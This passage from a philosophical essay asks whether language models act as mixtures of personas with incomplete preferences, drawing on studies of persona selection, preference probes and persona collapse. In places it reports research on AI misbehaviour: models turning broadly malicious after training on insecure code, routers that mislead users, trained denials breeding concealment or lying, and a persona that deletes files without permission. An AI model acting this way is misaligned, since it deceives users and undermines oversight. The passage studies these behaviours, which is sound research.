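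## Do language models behave as mixtures of personas?

The personas so far have been invented, with utilities chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The idea that real language models contain something similar became popular in September 2022, when the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators" on the forum LessWrong. Janus argued that a model trained to predict text is better understood as a simulator than as an agent, because it can produce the words of many characters without having the goals of any of them. Later that year, Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting a document well involves inferring what its author believes and intends.

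In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrated the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object at the start and then answers questions about it. A language model can answer without having picked one. Its answers gradually rule objects out, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, a conversation about careers may not settle whether the model is speaking as someone who would choose law or someone who would choose music, because it fits both.

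Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give a formal version. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next utterance, and z the speaker's hidden state, which includes emotions, beliefs and goals. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

The first factor is the probability that a speaker in state z would say u, and the second is the probability of that state given the conversation. The equation describes human text, and a base model satisfies it only to the extent that training has brought its predictions close to what people write. One can write any probability distribution as an average over some hidden variable, so the equation alone is a very weak claim. Kang and colleagues take from Andreas the substantive claim that the model has internal representations that correspond to the speaker's state.

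The weights p(z | c) depend on the context, which includes the question itself, whereas the theory of random draws assumes the same weights for every menu. Suppose Persona 1 has a weight of 0.6 when the menu contains A and B, but mentioning the higher salary of A+ lowers that weight to 0.3. The model chooses B 40% of the time from the first menu and 70% from the larger one. No random utility model allows B's share to rise when an option is added, although each persona here has a fixed ranking.

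### Updating on earlier answers

A Bayesian mixture of personas would treat each answer about preferences as evidence about which persona is answering, much as each answer in twenty questions is evidence about which objects remain possible. Suppose Persona 1 picks A over B 90% of the time, Persona 2 does 20% of the time, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The probability that the first answer is A is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. If it is A, Persona 1's weight rises to 0.87, and the probability that the second answer is A rises to 81%. If it is B, Persona 1's weight falls to 0.16, and the probability that the second answer is A falls to 31%. Averaged over the two possible first answers, the probability that the second answer is A is 0.62 × 0.81 + 0.38 × 0.31, which is again 62%.

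This equality is an instance of the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used it in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* to test whether models learn from the examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would. In their example, a company has results for the first 50 patients in a drug trial and asks a model to fill in the other 50. The invented patients contain no new information, so on average they should not change the forecast for the next real one. It also should not matter whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first, a property called exchangeability. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, under mild conditions, an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture in which a hidden variable stays fixed and the observations are independent draws given that variable.

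Falck and colleagues ran three experiments with simple artificial data on models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families, including GPT-4. The martingale property held when the models generated short sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way Bayesian learning requires. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) applies these results to simulated people and infers that whether a model predicts like a Bayesian depends on how it was trained.

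Later work mostly treats Bayesian prediction as an approximation. According to *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), failures of exchangeability rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but a model can still compress a sequence of data almost as well as a Bayesian predictor. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to restore the Bayesian assumption by making generation less sensitive to order and filtering out data that violate it. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) drops exchangeability and defines the martingale property directly on a model's successive answers to a question. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) still uses the mixture view. It models next-token prediction as a Bayesian average over hidden tasks, then simplifies each task to a process in which the next token depends only on the last few.

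The martingale tests do not settle whether models are mixtures of personas. A mixture of personas can fail them, because even a single character violates exchangeability if it gets bored of giving the same answer. A single noisy utility with independent errors passes, because its probability of picking A stays at, say, 60% whatever it answered before. The drift does count against a simpler hypothesis, in which the model settles on a persona once and every later answer is an independent draw from that persona's choices.

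### Base models and the variety of human replies

Kang and colleagues tested the mixture idea by comparing seven base models with versions that had gone through post-training. Each model saw part of a conversation and wrote the next human turn eight times. The conversations came from Reddit, two collections of chats with AI systems, and two sets of dialogues about bookings or travel plans. On Reddit, three of the pairs gave these results:

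| Model | Perplexity of human replies | Perplexity of its own replies | Effective number of distinct replies | Similarity to human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 13.2 | 19.3 | 6.4 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 23.2 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 6.2 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-24B, instruct | 13.4 | 10.4 | 5.1 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 6.4 | 0.97 |
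| Qwen2.5-14B, instruct | 32.2 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 0.77 |

A perplexity of 13 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 13 equally likely options. A model that reproduced the distribution of human replies exactly would have about the same perplexity on its own replies as on human ones. The base models come fairly close, with somewhat higher perplexity on their own replies. After post-training, the Qwen model has very low perplexity on its own replies and much higher perplexity on human ones. The last column shows the MAUVE score, which compares two collections of text and equals 1 when they are statistically indistinguishable.

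The advantage of base models has exceptions. On the booking dialogues, the two post-trained Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher on MAUVE than their base versions (0.75 against 0.71 for the 14-billion-parameter model). The comparison also does not separate the effect of training from that of prompting, because the base models continued the transcript while the others were instructed to play the user.

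In one travel-planning example, the user has a private list of preferences, and the travel agent opens by asking how the user is. Simulating this user, the base model answered that it was doing great, much as the human had, while the post-trained model asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Post-trained simulators received three to seven times as many preference labels per utterance as people or base models, partly because they repeated the wording of their instructions.

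A mixture of speakers should produce varied replies, but so would a single speaker with many ways to phrase things. The measures compare wording and meaning, so they don't show whether the speakers behind two different replies would make different choices. Kang and colleagues point out one consequence of the mixture view that does bear on choices. A short description, such as an age and an occupation, fits many people, so two runs may add contradictory traits. The researchers don't regard this as an error, because each run has narrowed the description to a different group. An experimenter who wants a consistent person has to add each new trait to the context, or start with a long life story that fits fewer people.

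### Selecting an Assistant

Kang and colleagues think post-training largely removes this flexibility by making the personality part of z mostly independent of the context, so the model shows the same personality whatever the conversation suggests. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, more of the mixture remains. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over possible Assistants, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then acts as evidence, raising the weight of Assistants who would have given the reinforced reply and lowering the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution, which the context can shift further.

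Suppose a helpful Assistant has a weight of 0.99 and a malicious one has a weight of 0.01. The helpful Assistant puts a security flaw into code 1% of the time, and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. If training examples acted as Bayesian evidence, one example with such a flaw would raise the malicious Assistant's weight to 0.34, and a second would raise it to 0.96. If the user had asked for insecure code, both Assistants might have written it equally often, in which case the weights would not change.

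In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests later expressed a desire to harm people, but models trained on the same code with explicit requests for it did not become broadly malicious. In another, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were speaking in the 19th century. The persona selection model explains these results well, because the same kind of person would show both the trained behaviour and the new one. Even so, Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training only conditions the model's predictions.

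In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's message to continue, which ended just before a coin landed. One outcome would assign the model a probability problem, and the other a script for poisoning a city's water supply. In the model's continuations, the coin landed on the side that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 variants, while the base model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant was not speaking in these texts, so either its preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user, or the model had preferences that belonged to no character. In the first case, post-training had changed the other personas themselves as well as their weights in the mixture.

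Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on what else, besides its personas, might drive a model's behaviour. At one extreme is the operating system view, in which the model is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to characters. At the other, the model is an alien agent, nicknamed the shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. The router view falls between these and holds that the model has learned only a simple rule for choosing characters. For example, a model might be able to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the topic comes up. The system would then mislead the user even though neither character lies. A router could likewise produce choices that serve an aim none of the characters has, and a list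 of their utilities would not reveal that aim.

*The Assistant Axis* identifies a direction in the internal activations of several models that tracks how far a model is operating as its usual Assistant persona. Movement away from the Assistant end predicts harmful or bizarre behavior. Marks and colleagues note that the same axis exists in the base versions of these models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. This fits the idea that post-training selects a character from an existing range, although other studies have found a small share of internal features that exist only after post-training.

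### How many different people?

A language model asked to play many different people may not express a different set of preferences for each one. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 character descriptions with 26 attributes each, such as age, country, political ideology and hobbies. Eight post-trained models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as each character, and the researchers compared the results with the answers of 2,058 people.

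"Persona collapse" is a loss of diversity among simulated characters. One measure, coverage, is the share of people whose answers are close to those of at least one simulated character. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across models. A second measure estimates how many independent ways the answers vary around a typical point. Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage but scored only 7.3 on this second measure, against 14.4 for people. The only model that exceeded the human score had a coverage of 0.06, so its characters were diverse but rarely resembled real respondents.

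Following the descriptions more faithfully did not help. In every model whose characters matched their assigned traits closely, high and low scorers on a trait differed by more than six standard deviations on average, whereas groups of people usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations on such traits. Increasing the number of characters from 50 to 1,100 hardly improved coverage, and extra training for role play reduced it, from 0.47 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 in a version trained on literary characters. That version gave the middle answer to 84% of the personality items but used the widest range of answers of any model on a set of moral dilemmas.

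The study measured answers to personality questions, not preferences, and it did not include any base models. But if preferences collapse in a similar way, many persona descriptions will produce only a few distinct utility functions, so adding personas to the set will often leave the unanimous preferences unchanged.

The choice of model also affects how a persona behaves. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, set up simulated social networks in which different models took turns playing the same characters. From the wording of a post, they could identify the model 92% of the time and the character only 33% of the time, though that was still 14 times better than chance. In networks with four models, the model accounted for 32% of the variation in how many comments a post received, and the character for 6%. These results concern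 style and popularity rather than preference, but they make it risky to assume that a named persona has the same utilities in every model.

### A shared direction for preferences

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and had each model choose which to complete. They used these choices to estimate a utility for each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations after it has read the task. The weights define a direction in activation space, the "preference vector".

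The first probes used only the default Assistant, with no persona prompt. On new tasks, their predictions correlated with the estimated utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers held out a whole topic at a time, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

A probe could achieve this by recognising the kinds of task that the Assistant likes. Gilg and colleagues therefore kept the tasks the same and changed the persona. They prompted Gemma to act as a mathematician, a strategist who wants power, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a probe that only predicted what the Assistant would like should have done worse than chance on them. Instead, the Assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.243.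 Its weights were the same, but the persona prompt had changed the activations.

A correlation of 0.243 is modest and accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, but the pattern was consistent. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of the seven personas and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's own utilities did, with an average correlation of about 0.44. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation on personas outside the training set from 0.49 to 0.71.

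Another test compared replies to 500 harmful requests with replies to harmless requests on the same topics. Under the Assistant persona, Gemma's probe scored the harmless replies higher by an average of 4.52. Under the evil persona, it scored the harmful ones higher by 1.15. A similar probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which encodes what the text is about, scored the harmless replies higher under both personas. The reversal is less robust than the main result because it appeared only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the activations at the end of the reply. In the other conditions, the gap shrank but did not change sign.

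The preference vector also affected what Gemma chose. The researchers added it to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. Across the six prompted personas, the chance of choosing the first task rose from about 5% at the strongest negative setting to about 95% at the strongest positive one. The vector could make even the evil persona choose a helpful task, so it was not simply making the model follow its persona prompt more closely. The same methods had no comparable effect in Qwen.

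If one underlying agent were playing all the personas, the probes might have picked up that agent's preferences. Gilg and colleagues checked whether the probes' errors leaned toward the Assistant's preferences and found that they leaned more toward those of whichever persona had supplied the training data. After they controlled for the utilities of the persona under test, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and at 0.29 with the Assistant's. When they also controlled for the training persona's utilities, the Assistant's correlation was second to the mathematician's and about equal to Aura's and the strategist's. They found no clear attractor that was independent of the persona, although this comparison could miss an agent whose preferences resembled none of the seven personas'.

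Personas can share this machinery and still have separate utilities. Suppose one internal direction represents how good an option is for whichever persona is active. In the career example, A would score higher on this direction under Persona 1, and B would score higher under Persona 2. A multi-utility representation would still need a separate utility for each persona. The shared direction would also not supply the common scale that averaging requires. Gilg and colleagues could estimate each persona's utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit. They also found several unrelated directions that track preferences, and there is no reason to take the units from any one of them.

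The experiments also provide little evidence about mixing. Each prompt described one persona, so the results show that a model can switch from one set of preferences to another, but not that it averages over several when the prompt leaves the persona open. For each persona, the method fits one number per task and treats the remaining variation in choices as random error, so it would fit a single ranking to the Assistant even if the Assistant's choices came from a mixture of characters.

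It is also unclear how far the sharing extends to personas created by fine-tuning rather than prompting. In the small model Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary Assistant also worked on eleven characters that other researchers had fine-tuned. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, probes barely transferred between the sadist and the Assistant, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. They suggest that small models may compress preferences into a shared space, while larger ones may keep them more separate.

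### Whose preferences?

If one model can produce conflicting choices under different prompts, the preferences could belong to any of several candidate agents. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss how to individuate minds in language models in *Where is the Mind?*, and they favour three candidates. The first is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. The second, the instance-persona view, ties the mind to a persona within a conversation, and the third, the model-persona view, ties it to a persona of the model more generally. The model itself is a weaker candidate because its behaviour varies so much between contexts that few coherent beliefs or desires fit all of it. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because a conversation may run on many machines, each of which may handle many other conversations.

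Beckmann and Butlin base their case for the virtual instance on the continuity within a conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has objected that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. They reply that the model stores internal information about every earlier token and uses it to predict the next one. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on this information through 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers. However, the model need not have settled on an answer in advance to have this continuity. When a user regenerates the end of a game of twenty questions and gets a different object, the stored information is the same both times, so it cannot have fixed the answer.

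Gilg and colleagues think that something can fare well or badly only if its preferences are broadly consistent, which makes personas better candidates for this than models. On that view, the evil persona and the Assistant are separate subjects with different rankings, and their disagreement does not by itself make either's preferences incomplete.

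## The argument from many personas to incomplete preferences

Suppose that a language model's answers do come from several personas, and that these personas want different things. To conclude that the model has incomplete preferences, we need five premises:

1. The model's answers are a mixture of the answers that different personas would give.
2. Each persona has complete and coherent preferences.
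3. In the context at hand, more than one persona keeps substantial weight.
4. These personas agree about some pairs of options and disagree about others.
5. The model weakly prefers one option to another exactly when all of these personas do.

In the career example, the personas disagree about A and B, so by premise 5 the model weakly prefers neither to the other, and its preferences are therefore incomplete. The personas agree that A+ is better than A, so the model prefers A+ to A, and we can use A+ in the small-improvement test.

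Premise 2 is not needed for this conclusion. If one persona cannot compare A with B, then the personas do not unanimously favour either option, and the model still has no preference between them. Premise 2 supports the more specific claim that the utility functions in the model's multi-utility representation belong to its personas. Only premise 5 excludes a model that has complete preferences because it ranks options by the average of its personas' utilities. Premises 1, 3 and 4 could all be true of such a model.

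### Do personas rank everything?

The evidence about persona mixtures partly supports premise 1 as an approximation, and makes premise 3 more plausible for base models than for models whose post-training has concentrated the weight on an Assistant. The problem with premise 2 is that most personas are only sketches. The description "a retired teacher who likes gardening" doesn't determine whether she would rather live by the sea or near her sister. We could say that this persona has no preference, in which case premise 2 is false. Or we could divide the sketch into all the teachers who fit it, each specified fully enough to have a complete ranking. Premise 2 is then true by construction, but the "personas" are little more than utility functions.

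Researchers can avoid the problem by writing personas with explicit priorities. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 24 persona prompts built from weights on material payoffs, inequality and the environment, with some variation in how much the persona cares about other people's payoffs. A persona with all three priorities gives each a weight of one third. The researchers can compare these intended weights with the ones they infer from the model's choices. But a single set of weights is enough to rank any two outcomes described in these terms, so the personas have complete preferences by design. The one exception is a persona that gives no weight to anything, for which the researchers have no target weights.

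Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for a stable character that a model can return to in different contexts. They find partial evidence for at least three: the helpful Assistant, an evil character and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. A model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona, because the Assistant may be playing the role. An Assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, whereas a model more deeply induced to be Voldemort does not. If most characters are roles played by the Assistant, they may add few preferences of their own. Even the stable personas are only broadly coherent, which is a much weaker condition than having a complete ranking.

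It is also unclear when a change in preferences creates a new persona. When Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "you adore cheese" to a prompt, the model's task choices shifted to match. We could describe the result as the Assistant with a new taste, or as a different persona.

Premise 4 depends on which personas we count. An ascetic might prefer A to A+ because the higher salary would be a temptation. If the ascetic has any weight at all, the personas no longer agree that A+ is better. Given the range of people in its training data, a model could probably simulate someone who dissents from almost any comparison. If every such character counted, premise 5 would leave the model with hardly any preferences, not even one for A+ over A. Premise 3 avoids this by requiring substantial weight, but there is no obvious place to set the cutoff.

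### From disagreement to a missing preference

A persona mixture draws its answers at random, and nothing in the process checks whether the personas agree.

A developer could add such a check with a program that asks the model the same question in five separate conversations and reports a preference only if all five answers match. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the answers about A and B would all match only 9% of the time, so the program would usually report no preference. If Persona 2's weight were 0.01, the program would report a preference for A 95% of the time. But these incomplete preferences would belong to the model and the program together, because the model on its own would still answer "A" or "B".

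Without an added rule like this, premise 5 is a decision about how to interpret the model. Interpretationism, which Beckmann and Butlin discuss in connection with the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, offers one way to assess that decision. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Unanimity predicts the model's behaviour only moderately well. It predicts that the model will choose A+ over A, but unlike the mixture, it does not predict how often the model will choose A over B.

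A defender of premise 5 could reply that unanimity is simpler, and more stable because it does not depend on the weights. These are good reasons to summarize the personas this way, but the summary need not be what the model prefers.

### Permissible rankings and the jury analogy

The best philosophical support for premise 5 comes from work on incommensurable values. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, ask whether Einstein or Bach was more of a genius. The answer depends on how we weight different kinds of achievement, and more than one weighting is reasonable. Each reasonable weighting produces a permissible ranking. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking places it higher, and the two are equally good if every permissible ranking ties them. If the permissible rankings disagree, the options are incommensurable.

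This has the same form as premise 5, with permissible rankings in place of personas. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the rankings to the members of a jury, and suggest that a person with mixed feelings is like a jury whose members disagree. They also observe that someone forced to choose between incommensurable options may choose differently on different occasions. If we can describe a conflicted person's overall judgment by what all the jurors accept, perhaps we can describe a model's preferences by what all its personas accept.

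Hájek and Rabinowicz also explain why a large majority of jurors is not enough. Suppose three jurors rank four options from best to worst:

| First juror | Second juror | Third juror |
|---|---|---|
| R | Q | P |
| Q | P | S |
| P | S | R |
| S | R | Q |

Two of the three jurors rank Q above P, two rank R above Q, and two rank S above R, yet all three rank P above S. With 101 options and 100 jurors, the same construction gives a 99% majority at every step, and all the jurors rank the first option above the last. So if a model counted as preferring whatever at least 99% of its persona weight favours, its preferences could form a cycle.

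Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option that nearly all the rankings favour "almost better". They use the idea against an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The argument uses a chain of populations, each larger and slightly worse off than the one before. If some steps are only almost better, the last population can be worse than the first. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024) calls the proposal a step forward, but argues that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only by accepting serious drawbacks. The jury analogy does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

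The analogy also has weaknesses when applied to personas. Hájek and Rabinowicz require unanimity mainly because, if A is better than B, people ought to prefer A, so it cannot be permissible to prefer B. This reason does not apply to personas, because a model can simulate characters whose preferences nobody should have, such as the evil persona. We could admit only reasonable personas to the jury, but its verdict would then be about which option is better, and the model might prefer a different one.

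The weights also measure different things. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow more reasonable rankings to count for more. A persona's weight is the probability that it supplies the answer, so an unreasonable persona may have a high weight.

A rival interpretation of the same rankings comes from some philosophers, including John Broome, who hold that apparent incommensurability is really vagueness. On one version of this view, A is better than B, worse than B or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. Applied to a language model, this would mean that the model prefers A or prefers B, but there is no fact yet about which, much as there is no fact about which object is the answer when a model hosts twenty questions. The model's preferences would then be complete but unsettled, and premise 5 would be false. Hájek and Rabinowicz think their own account is more plausible for values, mainly because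 they define "better" in terms of what people ought to prefer, but that reason does not help us choose between the two interpretations of a model.

### Wang's ensemble

Wang turns the jury analogy into a proposal for building AI agents. The agent would contain several reward models, which each score options by a weighted sum of the same objectives, with slightly different weights. If every model scores one option higher, the agent prefers it. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models' rankings differ, the agent identifies the choice as hard.

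Wang's example is a choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for value and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 4 and 9. A reward model that weights the two equally gives Lisbon 6 and Barcelona 6.5. One that gives value a weight of 0.6 gives Lisbon 6.4 and Barcelona 6. The agent has no preference because the two models rank the cities differently. A discount that raises Lisbon's value score to 8.5 does not change this, but if the value score rose above 9, Lisbon would score higher under both models.

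In such an agent, premise 5 would be true by design. Wang explores the idea only conceptually and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using a single reward model. Unlike in a persona mixture, where a language model samples one persona's answer, the designer includes only acceptable trade-offs, and every reward model scores every option before the agent acts.

Wang is also sceptical that language models make choices at all. A model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona predicts what a decision-maker would say, and it has no objective of its own to save money or enjoy the seafood. Wang thinks this is true even of models that act as agents, because they work the same way underneath. If Wang is right, the personas may still disagree, but there is no chooser beyond them whose preferences premise 5 could describe.

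This objection is strongest for a model that only gives advice. When an agent decides which of two changes to make to a program, the program changes whether or not we call the decision role-play, so we have a reason to describe the pattern in such decisions. Wang considers this behavioural approach but argues that choices alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This seems too pessimistic about equality, because an experimenter can apply the small-improvement test to choices. Uncertainty is harder to exclude, since an agent that is unsure which option is better may still be unsure after one is slightly improved.

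Asking the model directly may not help. Wang points out that a model could learn to label choices as hard by predicting which ones people find hard, without comparing the options itself.

### A single Assistant with gaps in its preferences

Varied answers need not come from several personas or from noise. One Assistant persona might have nearly all the weight and be unable to compare A with B, so that premises 2 and 3 would both be false. Suppose it judges careers by how secure and how satisfying they are:

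| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Satisfaction | 3 | 4 | 5 |

These are the same utilities as those of Persona 1 and Persona 2, with new names. If the Assistant has no fixed rate of exchange between security and satisfaction, its preferences have the same multi-utility representation as before, even though there is only one character.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend models of this kind for people, because a single utility function cannot represent values that have no common measure. They also argue that developers should align a general-purpose assistant with the norms of its role rather than with anyone's preferences. An Assistant that followed such norms could easily have gaps in its preferences. The norms might require accuracy and forbid harm, but give no reason to prefer one good way of organising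 an answer to another.

Training may remove some of these gaps. Developers often train models on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that the people judging usually have to pick one answer and cannot say that the two are incomparable. Benavoli et al. prove that a person in this position will look irrational to a system that learns from the choices, because the person may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. If people who cannot compare two answers pick the first one 60% of the time, a reward model fitted to their choices will score that answer higher, and training will slightly favour it. The Assistant could therefore acquire a preference that none of those people had.

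The Assistant's traits may also conflict without producing a stable gap in its preferences. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model agreed in its reasoning, but it began its reply by saying that this was incorrect, then apologised and said that it was true. They suspect that the model represented the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as inclined to answer "no" to such questions. If preferences conflict in this way, the model's choices could be incoherent, and no preorder would describe them.

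### An Assistant that sounds balanced

Another possibility is that the Assistant has learned to avoid taking sides. Suppose post-training rewards replies such as "both careers have their merits". The Assistant may then decline to rank A and B, and decline again when A+ replaces A. Its replies pass the small-improvement test for incomplete preferences, but it may still have a complete ranking that affects what it does when it has to act.

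Marks and colleagues discuss a similar problem with confidential instructions. They expect that training a model to falsely deny knowing its instructions would make the Assistant more willing to lie. Training it to say that it cannot reveal them avoids this. They also warn that a model trained to deny having moral status might infer that the Assistant believes otherwise and is hiding it. By the same reasoning, training a model to say "I have no preference" could produce an Assistant that has none, or one that conceals its preferences. "I would rather not take sides" is a safer reply to train because it can be honest whether or not the Assistant has a preference.

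An Assistant that tries to seem even-handed might also alternate between the options in forced choices, which would produce a split near 50% even if it preferred one of them.

### The model, the persona and the population

Premise 5 assigns preferences to "the model", which Beckmann and Butlin consider a weak candidate for having any. If the model has no preferences, there are none for premise 5 to describe.

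If preferences belong to personas, two personas can disagree without either one's preferences being incomplete. A conversation that drifts from the Assistant to Aura does not involve incomplete preferences either, whether we say that one mind has changed its preferences or that a second mind has replaced the first.

A better candidate for premise 5 is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, at a point when the context still fits several personas. This state may not last long. In a preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which a model had come to speak as Aura, and asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then edited the stored activations from its earlier replies, moving them toward the Assistant while leaving the text unchanged, and it called itself a "language model" every time. So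 speaking as one persona makes the model more likely to speak as that persona again, and later in the conversation only one persona may have substantial weight.

The preferences could also belong to a population. A base model that answers "A" 60% of the time may be predicting that 60% of the people who might have written the text would choose law. Economists call unanimity across these people the Pareto criterion, and it leaves many options unranked. These gaps can reflect disagreement between people even if each person has complete preferences. This is probably the most natural reading for base models.

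### Dropping the unanimity premise

Without premise 5, the argument still supports a conclusion about choices. Suppose the first four premises are true, errors are rare, and the personas' weights do not change with the menu. The model will nearly always choose A+ over A. Its choice between A and B will vary from run to run, and replacing A with A+ will hardly change how often it chooses B. No single ranking will describe what it does in every run.

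The personas' unanimous preferences still form an incomplete preorder with a multi-utility representation. We can use this preorder to identify the choices the model will make regardless of which persona answers, but we no longer have to treat it as the model's preferences.

For many practical purposes, that is enough. If every persona with any weight refuses to delete a user's files without permission, a developer can expect refusals whichever persona is active. If the personas disagree, the developer also needs to know their weights. A persona that is willing to delete the files would do so in about 200 of 10,000 independent runs if its weight were 2%, and in about 4,000 if its weight were 40%.

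## Tests that separate a persona mixture from one noisy utility

If a language model is a persona mixture, replacing A with A+ should hardly change how often it chooses B. If it has one noisy utility, B should become much rarer. Suppose the model chooses A over B in 60% of trials and A+ over A in 99%, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 and 99 to 1. Softmax odds multiply along a chain, so the odds for A+ over B are 148.5 to 1, and a model with one noisy utility should choose A+ in 99.3% of trials. Under the mixture, the 60% is Persona 1's weight, and the raise doesn't change either persona's choice, so the model should still choose A+ over B in only about 60% of trials.

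| Menu | One noisy utility (softmax) | Persona mixture |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 60% | A 60% |
| A or A+ | A+ 99% | A+ 99% |
| A+ or B | A+ 99.3% | A+ about 60% |
| A, A+ or B | A+ 98.3%, A 1.0%, B 0.7% | A+ about 60%, B about 40% |

The two accounts differ because one noisy utility measures everything on a single scale. On that scale, at temperature 1, A scores 0.4 higher than B and A+ scores 4.6 higher than A, so the raise would have to matter eleven times as much as the difference between law and music.

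### Logit, probit and slips

Economists call the softmax version the logit model. In the probit model, the errors follow a normal distribution, and the probability of choosing x over y is Φ(u(x) − u(y)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and utility is measured in standard deviations of the difference between two errors. A rate of 60% corresponds to a utility difference of 0.25, and a rate of 99% to a difference of 2.33. These differences add up to 2.58, so the probit model predicts that A+ is chosen over B 99.5% of the time, which is nearly the same as the logit prediction.

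In a slip model, the agent has a fixed ranking but sometimes gives the opposite answer. A single slip rate for all pairs cannot produce both 60% and 99%. If each pair has its own slip rate, the agent could rank A+ first, A second and B third, and slip 40% of the time on A and B but 1% of the time on A and A+. The model then predicts only that A+ beats B more than half the time, which fits a rate of 60%. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, object that an agent can be extremely unreliable under this approach, because a near-even split counts as a high error rate. A defender of the approach would have to explain why a language model slips forty times as often when choosing between law and music as when choosing between two legal jobs.

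The mixture's prediction of 60% also assumes that the raise is too small to change any persona's ranking of law and music. If many personas who prefer B to A would take A+ over B, the rate could be as high as 100%. It could not be much lower than 60%, because at least 59% of the weight must rank A+ above A and A above B. A single observation of 99.3% is therefore compatible with some mixture. An experimenter can address this by testing raises of many sizes. If a $100 raise settles the choice between two otherwise identical jobs nearly every time, and also settles the choice between law and music, one scale is the better explanation.

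### The pony and the bicycles

Logit and probit both satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, an agent that chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, must choose x over z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. In the career example, the model would have to choose A+ over B at least 99% of the time.

The standard objection to a single noisy utility is a story that Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes credited to L. J. Savage in 1965 and that *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately picks it over the first bicycle but still hesitates between it and the pony. This is the small-improvement test with probabilities in place of preferences.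 The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had described the same pattern in 1958 with bundles of goods.

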